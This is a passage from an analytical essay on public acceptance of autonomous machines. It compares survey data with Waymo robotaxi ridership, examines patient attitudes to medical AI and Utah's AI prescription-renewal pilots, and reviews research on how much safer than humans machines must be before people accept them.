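A rough calculation shows how few people Waymo needs. The 4,000 cars Stumpf reports provide about 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 a day for each car. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's service area in each city, which add up to about 1,600 square miles. At an assumed average of 5,000 people per square mile, about 8 million people live in those areas, roughly 6 million of them adults. San Francisco is far more crowded than that average, and Phoenix is less so.

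If *w* is the share of adults who are willing to ride and *r* is the number of rides each of them takes per week, then:

weekly rides = 6,000,000 × *w* × *r*

The table applies the national survey results to those 6 million adults. The last column assumes that each willing person takes two robotaxi rides a week and that each car still provides 125.

| Who counts as willing | Willing adults | Weekly rides each must take to reach 500,000 | Largest fleet they could fill |
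|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, extremely or very comfortable, 7% | 420,000 | 1.2 | 6,700 |
| YouGov, would choose driverless at the same price, 9% | 540,000 | 0.9 | 8,600 |
| Pew, at least somewhat comfortable, 23% | 1,380,000 | 0.4 | 22,100 |
| Batur and Pendyala, comfortable riding alone, 24.7% | 1,482,000 | 0.3 | 23,700 |

The surveys and the ridership figures can both be right, because a minority of people could account for all of Waymo's current rides. If only the 7 percent who feel very comfortable were willing to ride, each would need to take about five rides a month. If everyone who feels at least somewhat comfortable were willing, one or two rides a month each would be enough.

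The same numbers give an estimate of how many cars Waymo might fill before it runs out of willing riders. The company plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, people familiar with the plans told Semafor. If only the 7 percent would ride, Waymo could fill about 6,700 cars, fewer than it plans to have by the end of 2026. With the 23 percent, it could fill about 22,100, slightly more than it plans to have by the end of 2027.

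Two rides a week is a guess, and many people take taxis much less often. At one ride a week each, the limits would halve, and the 7 percent could fill only about 3,400 cars. Waymo already has more cars than that, so either its keenest customers ride more than once a week or many of its customers are less keen. Tourists and new territory both raise the limits. If Waymo served twice as many people with the same attitudes, it could fill twice as many cars.

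Market shares offer a rough check. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If people willing to ride accounted for only 23 percent of that spending, robotaxis would already have about two thirds of the business they could win in San Francisco (15 ÷ 23) and could grow there by only about half.

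That limit is probably too low. People who use ride-hailing apps are likely more open to robotaxis than the average adult, and robotaxis can also attract people who would otherwise have driven or taken a bus. Waymo also charges higher fares, so its share of spending is larger than its share of trips.

Public acceptance would limit robotaxis much more if strangers had to share the cars. Only 16.1 percent of people in the Heartbeat survey said they would feel comfortable sharing an autonomous vehicle with strangers. Sharing could make rides cheaper, but robotaxi companies would then have some of the same problem as airlines, because every passenger in a shared car has to be willing to ride.

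### Are riders different from the people who say no?

The people who ride differ from the average respondent. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.8 percent of adults aged 25 to 44 said they had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 65 and older. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. The share was 18.1 percent among people with graduate degrees, about six times the share among those with some college education or an associate degree.

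Part of the reason is that Waymo operates in cities where many young, well-paid graduates live. Batur and Pendyala found that people with graduate degrees were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable around autonomous vehicles as people who had not gone beyond high school. A national average therefore underestimates willingness to ride in central San Francisco. The table applies that average to Waymo's service areas, so its limits are probably too low.

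Most Americans also live in places without robotaxis. By Pew's figures, about 2 percent of all adults say they have ridden in one and feel extremely or very comfortable (40 percent of 5 percent), while nearly 5 percent feel that comfortable but have never ridden (5 percent of 93 percent). So roughly 70 percent of the adults who feel that comfortable have never ridden, most likely because they can't get a ride. When Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, tens of thousands of people had already signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

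### Is it novelty, or do people answer surveys badly?

Some passengers ride out of curiosity. Axios reports that Obi's respondents were willing to pay more for the novelty of a robotaxi. But curiosity can't explain most of the rides. Waymo provided about 17 million between late March and mid-November, nearly three for each of the roughly 6 million adults in its service areas. Tourists took some of them, but many passengers must have ridden more than once.

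Waymo is also trying to sell to regular customers. In June it began inviting frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to pay $29.99 a month for priority matching, free cancellations and 10 percent back in credits (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). At the average San Francisco fare, the credits from about 15 rides a month would cover the fee. The plan suggests that Waymo has riders who return often, though the number of subscribers would be better evidence.

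It is harder to tell how far people misjudge their own behaviour. YouGov found that 9 percent would choose a driverless taxi at the same price, while robotaxis take 15 or 16 percent of spending in three large markets at a higher price. People may be warier in surveys than when a car is waiting outside. But YouGov polled the whole country and those markets contain only people who order taxis, so the difference could arise even if everyone predicted their own choices correctly. To test this convincingly, researchers would have to ask people in a city with robotaxis whether they would ride and then check who did, and none of these surveys followed its respondents.

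Willingness to ride can also depend on the trip. In the survey that Kothari describes, only about 30 percent of parents living in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, though some of the other 70 percent may well ride in one themselves. A single national percentage doesn't show that someone can take a robotaxi home from a bar but refuse to send a child to school in one.

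### What limits robotaxis now?

The limit on how fast robotaxis spread today varies by place, but it is not a general unwillingness to ride. In California, the limit has recently become harder to identify.

In Waymo's newest cities, the number of cars limits ridership. Waymo had only dozens of cars each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. If each city had 50 cars and each car gave 20 rides a day, the three cities together could offer 21,000 rides a week, about one for each person on a waiting list of 20,000. Earlier, when Waymo served only 10 cities, Axios reported that the company would invite riders gradually in a new market until it had more cars and enough capacity to charge and maintain them. While cars are this scarce, persuading more people to ride lengthens the waiting list but doesn't increase the number of rides.

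A lack of permits keeps Waymo from launching its service in New York, and for a while it was also the limit on the company's growth in California. In mid-August, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties.

A technical problem is keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways, although the immediate barrier is legal. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026). Of the four dates, the legal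 one therefore depends on the technical one.

In an earlier pause, Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and began to bring them back at the end of July. Hubbard estimates that Californians took about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, then 357,000 in September. The timing suggests that the pause reduced ridership, though other things may also have changed over the summer.

On ordinary streets in California, Waymo no longer seems to be short of cars. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the state, while the number of rides fell by 3 percent. They drove about 8.2 miles for every ride, up from 6.7, and carried no passenger for 47.9 percent of all miles. If a shortage of cars had been limiting the number of rides, the extra driving should have produced more of them.

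Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand. He also thinks Waymo may have been preparing to enter new areas, or may have spread its cars less efficiently while freeway service was returning. MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026) describes Waymo's first national advertising campaign, which began in June. The campaign is another sign that Waymo needs customers, but it coincided with the football World Cup, so Waymo may just have wanted to reach a large audience.

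Weak demand at Waymo's prices doesn't necessarily mean people refuse to ride, since someone happy to take a driverless car may choose Lyft to save several dollars. If price is the obstacle, Waymo's cars should fill up once it cuts its fares to match Lyft's. If they stayed empty, unwillingness would be a much better explanation.

Whether Waymo can afford that cut depends on its costs, which it does not publish. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026, when it had about 3,000 cars. That is roughly $118,000 a car, which has to pay for the vehicle, charging, cleaning, repairs, remote staff and all the miles driven without a passenger. In September, Waymo also borrowed $5 billion to expand, about 14 times that annual revenue. Cost is therefore the most likely limit on its expansion in California's established markets, since lower fares would attract more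 of the people who are already willing to ride but bring in less money per ride.

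## Do patients accept medical tools that act without a doctor?

Few patients say they want software to diagnose them without a doctor, yet about half of American adults have used AI to help make an important health decision without consulting a professional. A medical tool, like a robotaxi, can attract many users even if most people would prefer a human. How many people would use one depends on what they get in return, which most surveys leave out.

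### When the doctor and the AI are equally accurate

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) report the largest survey of patients in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, which covered 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. They asked who should make a diagnosis if doctors and AI were equally accurate. Of those who answered, 72.9 percent wanted both to take part and the doctor to make the final decision, 6.6 percent wanted the doctor to work without AI, and 4.4 percent wanted AI alone.

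The question assumed equal accuracy and didn't mention a longer wait or a higher price, so choosing the doctor had no stated drawback. The doctor may also offer a conversation, an explanation and someone to hold responsible. The 4.4 percent are therefore the people who would give up the doctor for nothing in return, much like the 9 percent in YouGov's poll who would choose a driverless taxi at the same price. Patients may also have assumed that a doctor and an AI together would catch more mistakes than either alone.

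The condition is easy to miss because the paper's abstract says that patients preferred doctors to lead even if this made diagnosis slightly less accurate, but the 72.9 percent were not answering a question about that trade-off. In a different question that did involve a trade-off, 70.2 percent preferred an AI that could explain its decisions even if it was less accurate.

In the same survey, 42.9 percent said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make vital health decisions for them. That is almost ten times the share who wanted diagnosis by AI alone, so most people who would trust such a system still prefer to involve a doctor when they can.

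In a survey by Busch and colleagues, half of patients in very good health would let a highly accurate AI make vital decisions for them, compared with 26 percent of those in very poor health. Only 34 percent of all patients were open to AI for severe conditions, such as injuries from a traffic accident. The group in very poor health had just 196 people, and the survey used paper questionnaires from volunteers, about half of them in radiology departments. Even so, a tool for seriously ill patients may face more resistance than the overall figures suggest.

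A different question produced a much stronger preference for doctors. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults in November 2025 how they would most trust someone to reach a complex diagnosis:

- 62.8 percent chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise.
- 26.7 percent chose a doctor who made the diagnosis and then used AI to confirm it.
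- 7.8 percent chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviewed.

Respondents could not choose AI alone. The share who wanted a doctor without AI was more than nine times as large as in the hospital survey. Attitudes may have hardened in two years, but the two surveys can't establish a trend. Kirchberger asked about a complex case and didn't tell people that the AI was as accurate as the doctor. The respondents also came from an online panel, and two thirds were men.

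Kirchberger also found that 81 percent were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI without questioning it. A doctor who approves whatever the software recommends would do little to reassure these people.

Some patients are put off by AI even when a doctor remains in charge. *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) reports that people were less willing to book an appointment with doctors who advertised their use of AI, including for administrative work. The effects were relatively small, according to *Public perception of physicians who use AI* (JAMA Network Open, 2025).

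### How much is a doctor's presence worth?

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) measured what patients would give up to have a doctor present. The researchers, from Michigan State University and the University of Michigan, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of such visits, all at the same price, and chose one from each pair.

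The visits differed in six ways: how accurate the AI was compared with doctors, whether a clinician was present, what patients knew about the AI's training data, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital had each approved it. The researchers set each feature at random, so visits with and without a clinician had, on average, the same mix of accuracy, approvals and training data. If people chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician's presence was the reason.

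Including a clinician made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. People had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits: roughly 59 percent of those with a clinician and 41 percent of those without.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
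| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
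| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

Training data drawn disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference compared with no information.

In comments to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, Bracic called it surprising that performance mattered most. That ranking depends on the level of performance used as the starting point. The 32.5-point gap is between an AI that is better than a specialist and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want. Improving an AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician in the room.

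Adding up the effects gives a rough idea of what could make up for the absence of a clinician. An AI that is better than a specialist scores 32.5 with no clinician present. An AI that is only as good as a general practitioner scores 37.5 with a clinician present (19.1 + 18.4), so people would slightly prefer it. But with FDA approval, the better AI would score 43.6 and be preferred. FDA approval and local certification together add 18.9 points, about as much as the clinician. These sums assume that each feature adds the same number of points whatever else the visit offers, which the experiment did not establish.

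Patients seem willing to go without a doctor if the AI is accurate enough and has official approval. The experiment can't show how many would do so, because every visit involved AI and people had to pick one from each pair, even if they would have refused both. The description said only that a clinician was "present", and some people may have wanted a clinician to answer questions or examine the rash rather than to check the AI. Patients with chest pain might value these things more than patients with dry skin would.

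Patients want the reassurance of a clinician, but the shortage of clinicians that makes autonomous tools attractive could also make that reassurance hard to provide. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time or skill to oversee AI at each visit, or will be available at all.

### Half of Americans have used AI for a health decision

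*Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell) reports on a poll of 1,007 American adults by the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center. In 2026, 42 percent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. The share who thought AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64 to 55 percent. Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the usual disappointment after a new technology's early hype and expects trust to recover within two to five years.

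In the same poll, 51 percent said they had used AI to help make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Only 42 percent were open to AI in their care, so at least 9 percent of adults must have used it this way without being open to that. The most common use was understanding symptoms, at 62 percent, while 25 percent used AI to compare treatments and help choose one.

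These answers can be consistent. A person who asks a chatbot about a sore knee decides when to use it and can ignore what it recommends. When people read about AI "as part of their healthcare", they may think of something a hospital does to its patients. The chatbot is also available at night and often free, whereas a doctor's appointment can take weeks to get and may be expensive.

The 51 percent is better evidence of behaviour than a question about comfort, although it is still self-reported. It doesn't show that half of adults would accept an autonomous medical tool, because a chatbot normally can't prescribe anything and the patient decides whether to follow its advice. Many people are willing to act without a doctor, but fewer may be willing to let software decide for them.

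### Who checks the software?

Bracic and colleagues cite an autonomous tool that the FDA has cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A technician operates it, and the software makes the diagnosis itself instead of advising an eye specialist. Patients may have trouble getting an appointment with a specialist, so they could be choosing between a diagnosis by software and no diagnosis for months. None of the surveys offered that choice, so they probably underestimate how many people would use the tool where specialists are scarce.

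Utah has gone further by letting AI renew prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to request renewals from Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to one of the company's doctors. It cannot prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

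Doctronic's doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the renewals reach a pharmacist. After that, the AI may send renewals directly if the state agrees. Accounts of the next stage differ. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, done after the renewals have gone out, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases. In the last stage, doctors review random samples.

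A second Utah pilot lets software choose a patient's first treatment. Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, uses photographs of the face and other clinical information to choose a cream or other topical treatment from an approved list for acne that is not severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations.

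| Tool | What the software decides | Review before the decision takes effect | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether the patient has retinopathy | No specialist needed for the diagnosis | Depends on the clinic |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew a prescription | A doctor approves the first 250 in each medicine group | Doctors check decisions afterwards, then random samples |
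| Nolla Derm | Which topical acne treatment to prescribe | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients | Daily checks for 500 patients, then weekly samples |

In Utah, doctors, pharmacists and patients can all stop a renewal. Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor, and patients can ask for a human at any time. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

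### What happened in Utah?

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

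For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Too cautious | 9 |

If the AI had acted alone, about 6 in 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the first doctor was not yet ready to approve. A second doctor reviewed these cases and thought the renewal was appropriate in most of them. Counting approval by either doctor raises agreement with the AI from 91 to 97 percent. The 91 percent is the fairer figure because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

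All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, which would make some disagreement unavoidable. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

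Demand has been modest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, or eight or nine a day in a state of about 3.5 million people. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, though it recommended renewal in 72 percent of requests during the first five months. Some patients may have abandoned their requests or asked for medicines that weren't on the list, or the two figures may count different things.

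These numbers are weak evidence of whether patients accept medical decisions made without a doctor. Seven months after the launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal, so people who trusted only the doctor could use the service too. Others may have stayed away because their usual doctor renews prescriptions for free, or because they had never heard of Doctronic. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but the company would need to publish the number of returning patients to support that claim.

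### Capability is ahead of what these tools may do

AI can already diagnose cases far harder than a routine renewal. In a study Microsoft AI published in October 2026, an AI system and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could use reference materials.

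With a gap that large, patients who insisted on the physician's diagnosis would get 47 fewer correct answers in every 100 cases. Busch and colleagues' patients never had to consider such a gap, so the 4.4 percent who wanted AI alone doesn't show how patients would respond to this system. Some would still want a doctor to make the final decision, and keeping the AI's advantage would then depend on how often the doctor wrongly overruled it.

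The simulated cases leave out some of what happens in a clinic, where patients may forget a symptom, describe it badly or need a physical examination. The results also don't prove that a different system can renew prescriptions safely. But they make it hard to argue that autonomous tools are restricted to renewals and acne creams because they lack medical ability.

### Do patients, doctors, money or the law set the pace?

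The law has been the first obstacle to AI prescribing in the United States. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. A Utah programme can suspend state rules for a company while it tests a product. The state made exceptions for Doctronic to its rules on licensing, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

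The law appears to have been holding companies back. Doctronic and Nolla Health began operating once they had permission, and the state's presentation mentions about 40 proposals for further pilots. Companies would be unlikely to seek permission if they expected no patients.

Utah's permission may not be enough, because a state cannot waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to regulate AI that directly affects medical decisions, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raises the same issue about Nolla Health's app.

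Doctors have objected but have not stopped the programme. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards, and it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient and look for side effects or new drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Doctronic needs only enough willing doctors to run its service, so even if most doctors opposed AI prescribing, they could block it only by persuading politicians or regulators to act.

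Liability could become a larger obstacle as patient numbers grow. Every prescription in the Utah pilots goes out under a licensed doctor's name, patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford University, considers Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures a patient. Doctors may not want to put their names on thousands of renewals they haven't read, and insurers may charge a lot for coverage. But liability hasn't stopped the pilots from starting, because they found both doctors and a way to cover the risk.

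Revenue is a more immediate problem. At $4 each, all 2,317 requests would have brought in at most $9,268 over nine months, which is not enough to pay one full-time doctor. The service also saves little labour while a doctor has to approve each renewal. Doctronic needs either far more patients or less review, and less review requires the state's permission. Insurers might help by paying for AI care, but Utah officials are still examining whether insurers should do so.

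Patients' reluctance does not seem to be limiting these small pilots. Even if only 4.4 percent of Utah's roughly 2.5 million adults were willing to rely on AI alone, that would be about 110,000 people, nearly 50 times the number of requests Doctronic received. Many of them won't need a medicine on its list, but the company could still grow a lot before it runs out of willing users. Patients may have even less influence in hospitals, because they don't always get the chance to refuse AI in their care.

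Acceptance could still be the limit on tools that treat serious illness, since the sickest patients in the hospital survey were the least willing to let AI make vital decisions. Doctronic's next stage should provide better evidence about routine care. If patients know that no doctor will check a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and they still request renewals at the same rate, the doctor's approval was probably not what persuaded them to use the service.

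## How safe must a machine be before people accept it?

Most passengers in the Kingston study would consider a pilotless flight if its safety record were better than that of human-operated aircraft, though the question did not specify how much better. A car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver would already save lives, but Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11 percent of the Americans they surveyed would ride in one.

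### Risks people choose and risks they don't

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts by comparing the death rates of common activities with their estimated monetary benefits. He assumed that past accident records reveal lasting preferences. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his best-known conclusion, that the public will accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Starr also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

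Starr's estimate that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones rests on weak evidence. His line for involuntary risks had only four points, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. Because Starr held that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the entire gap he reported. Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk and the chance to avoid it were important. A driver has both, a robotaxi passenger can decline the ride but can't control the car, and a pedestrian has little of either.

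Fischhoff and colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, and in half of the judgments people wanted the activity to be safer. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. These participants wanted more safety in only 26 percent of judgments, but they still wanted motor vehicles (ordinary cars with human drivers) to be about five to eight times safer.

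The 1978 study also identified two groups of characteristics that shape how risky something feels, and Paul Slovic set out the account in its best-known form in 1987. "Dread" covers risks that people cannot control, that could kill many at once or that provoke a gut fear. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents scored human-run driving, flying and surgery as follows, on scales from 1 to 7:

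| Activity | Control over the risk | Potential to kill many at once | Dread | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Surgery | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 to 3.4 |

A number below 1 means people would tolerate more risk. The 75 people dreaded flying much more than driving but considered it safe enough already, so dread alone doesn't determine how much safety people demand. The exact numbers are noisy, since the group also wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. But the theory suggests that a robotaxi will face a stricter standard than an ordinary car, because it is new and gives its passenger about as little control as an airliner.

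### Measuring the demanded safety factor

The demanded safety factor, *k*, is how many times safer than a human a machine must be before people accept it. If *h* is the human risk and *m* is the machine's risk, people accept the machine when:

m ≤ h / k

A car as safe as a human driver satisfies k = 1. One that avoids half of all accidents satisfies k = 2, and one that avoids 90 percent satisfies k = 10.

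To estimate this factor, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody was asked to compare the two. Each question gave a level of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. People could answer that they would never accept the risk, or that it was hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable (Insurance Journal, 2018).

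The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted curves showing how acceptance fell as the risk rose. They then used the curves to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept. Half of respondents accepted 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 from self-driving ones. The ratio at that point is about 4, and the average across acceptance rates from 30 to 80 percent was 4.7. The usual summary, that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe, comes from these ratios.

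This ratio compares two acceptable risks, whereas *k* compares the machine with actual human driving. Given China's actual death rate of about 188 per million, half of respondents would not accept self-driving cars until they were about 376 times as safe as current traffic. But half would also reject human-driven cars until they were about 90 times as safe, and people in Tianjin travel in those every day, so the absolute answers clearly don't predict behaviour. The ratio is more informative, provided people exaggerate to the same degree about both kinds of car.

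Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and for property damage (3.5 in both countries).

The researchers also tested the result more directly by asking young Koreans to rate their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. The average was about 6.0 for a taxi driver of average safety and 4.6 for a self-driving taxi that was equally safe. A third group read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe and gave it 5.6, which was only about one point higher than the score for the equally safe one and not significantly different from the human driver's. That is consistent with k = 5, but the researchers didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might have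 been enough.

In their first study, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans to show on a slider how much safer than the average human driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driving for Uber or Lyft. At 75 and 90 percent fewer accidents than the average driver, people were more willing to ride with the human than in an equally safe self-driving car. In a later study, 1,925 Americans wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

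Those percentages can't be converted into *k* without knowing how much riskier some drivers are than others. Some of the 896 people in the second study may also have confused two measures of safety, because the question described safety as a reduction in the lifetime chance of dying in a crash but asked what percentage of drivers the car should outperform.

More recent British surveys suggest that many people would settle for less. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities. It used Britain's legal benchmark for automated vehicles, a careful and competent human driver:

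- 3.7 percent would use a vehicle slightly less safe than that driver.
- 36.8 percent would use one that was equally safe.
- 56.5 percent would use one that was slightly safer.
- About 75 percent would use one that was much safer.

More than half would therefore accept a *k* only slightly above 1 when measured against a careful driver, which would be a higher *k* against the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most of them considered the average driver an unacceptable standard, and they supported the "careful and competent" benchmark once they understood that it was higher. The workshops weren't designed to be nationally representative.

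Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that in a DG Cities survey, support for widespread adoption of automated vehicles rose from under half to nearly three quarters if they cut deaths and serious injuries by just 5 percent. If automated vehicles did a quarter of all driving, each would have to be about 20 percent safer than the human driver it replaced to achieve that cut, a *k* of 1.25. Respondents were judging a national policy, though, and might want a larger improvement before riding in one themselves.

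The British and Chinese results differ so much that people probably don't have a fixed safety threshold in mind. Liu, Yang and Xu asked about deaths per population, tiny numbers that most people find hard to judge. DG Cities used phrases such as "slightly safer", which respondents could interpret as they liked.

### Why do people demand more of machines?

One explanation is that people overrate their own driving. In Shariff and colleagues' first study, the median respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone that safe would need a car with a *k* of about 3 to match their own driving. The belief could be reasonable, because a few terrible drivers may cause most accidents, which would make most people safer than the average. The second study avoided this problem by asking people for their rank among American drivers. The median answer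 was the 76th percentile, although only half of drivers can be above the 50th.

People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more safety from self-driving cars, so the researchers tested whether lowering people's self-ratings would reduce that demand. In their third study, they told a random half of the participants that most people overestimate their own abilities. These participants then rated their own driving at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other half, and demanded less safety from human drivers. But their demands on self-driving cars didn't fall by a detectable amount, so correcting overconfidence may not make people more willing to ride in one.

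People may also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in 2015 with tasks such as predicting how well business students would perform. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, including wrong ones. All participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or a human. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. This effect, called algorithm aversion, could make each robotaxi crash unusually damaging to trust. Algorithm aversion can't fully explain the survey results, because respondents demanded more of self-driving cars without having watched one fail.

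The evidence on blame is mixed. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite research in which people judged a crash more severe when it involved a self-driving car than when it involved an ordinary car. They also cite Awad and colleagues, who found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. That result may not apply to robotaxis, which have no driver to share the blame.

People can feel betrayed and angry when a safety product causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of failing to one with a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of itself causing harm. They accepted almost twice the chance of a bad outcome to avoid the possibility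 of betrayal. Companies that advertise self-driving cars mainly as a way to save lives may therefore provoke a harsher reaction when one of the cars kills somebody.

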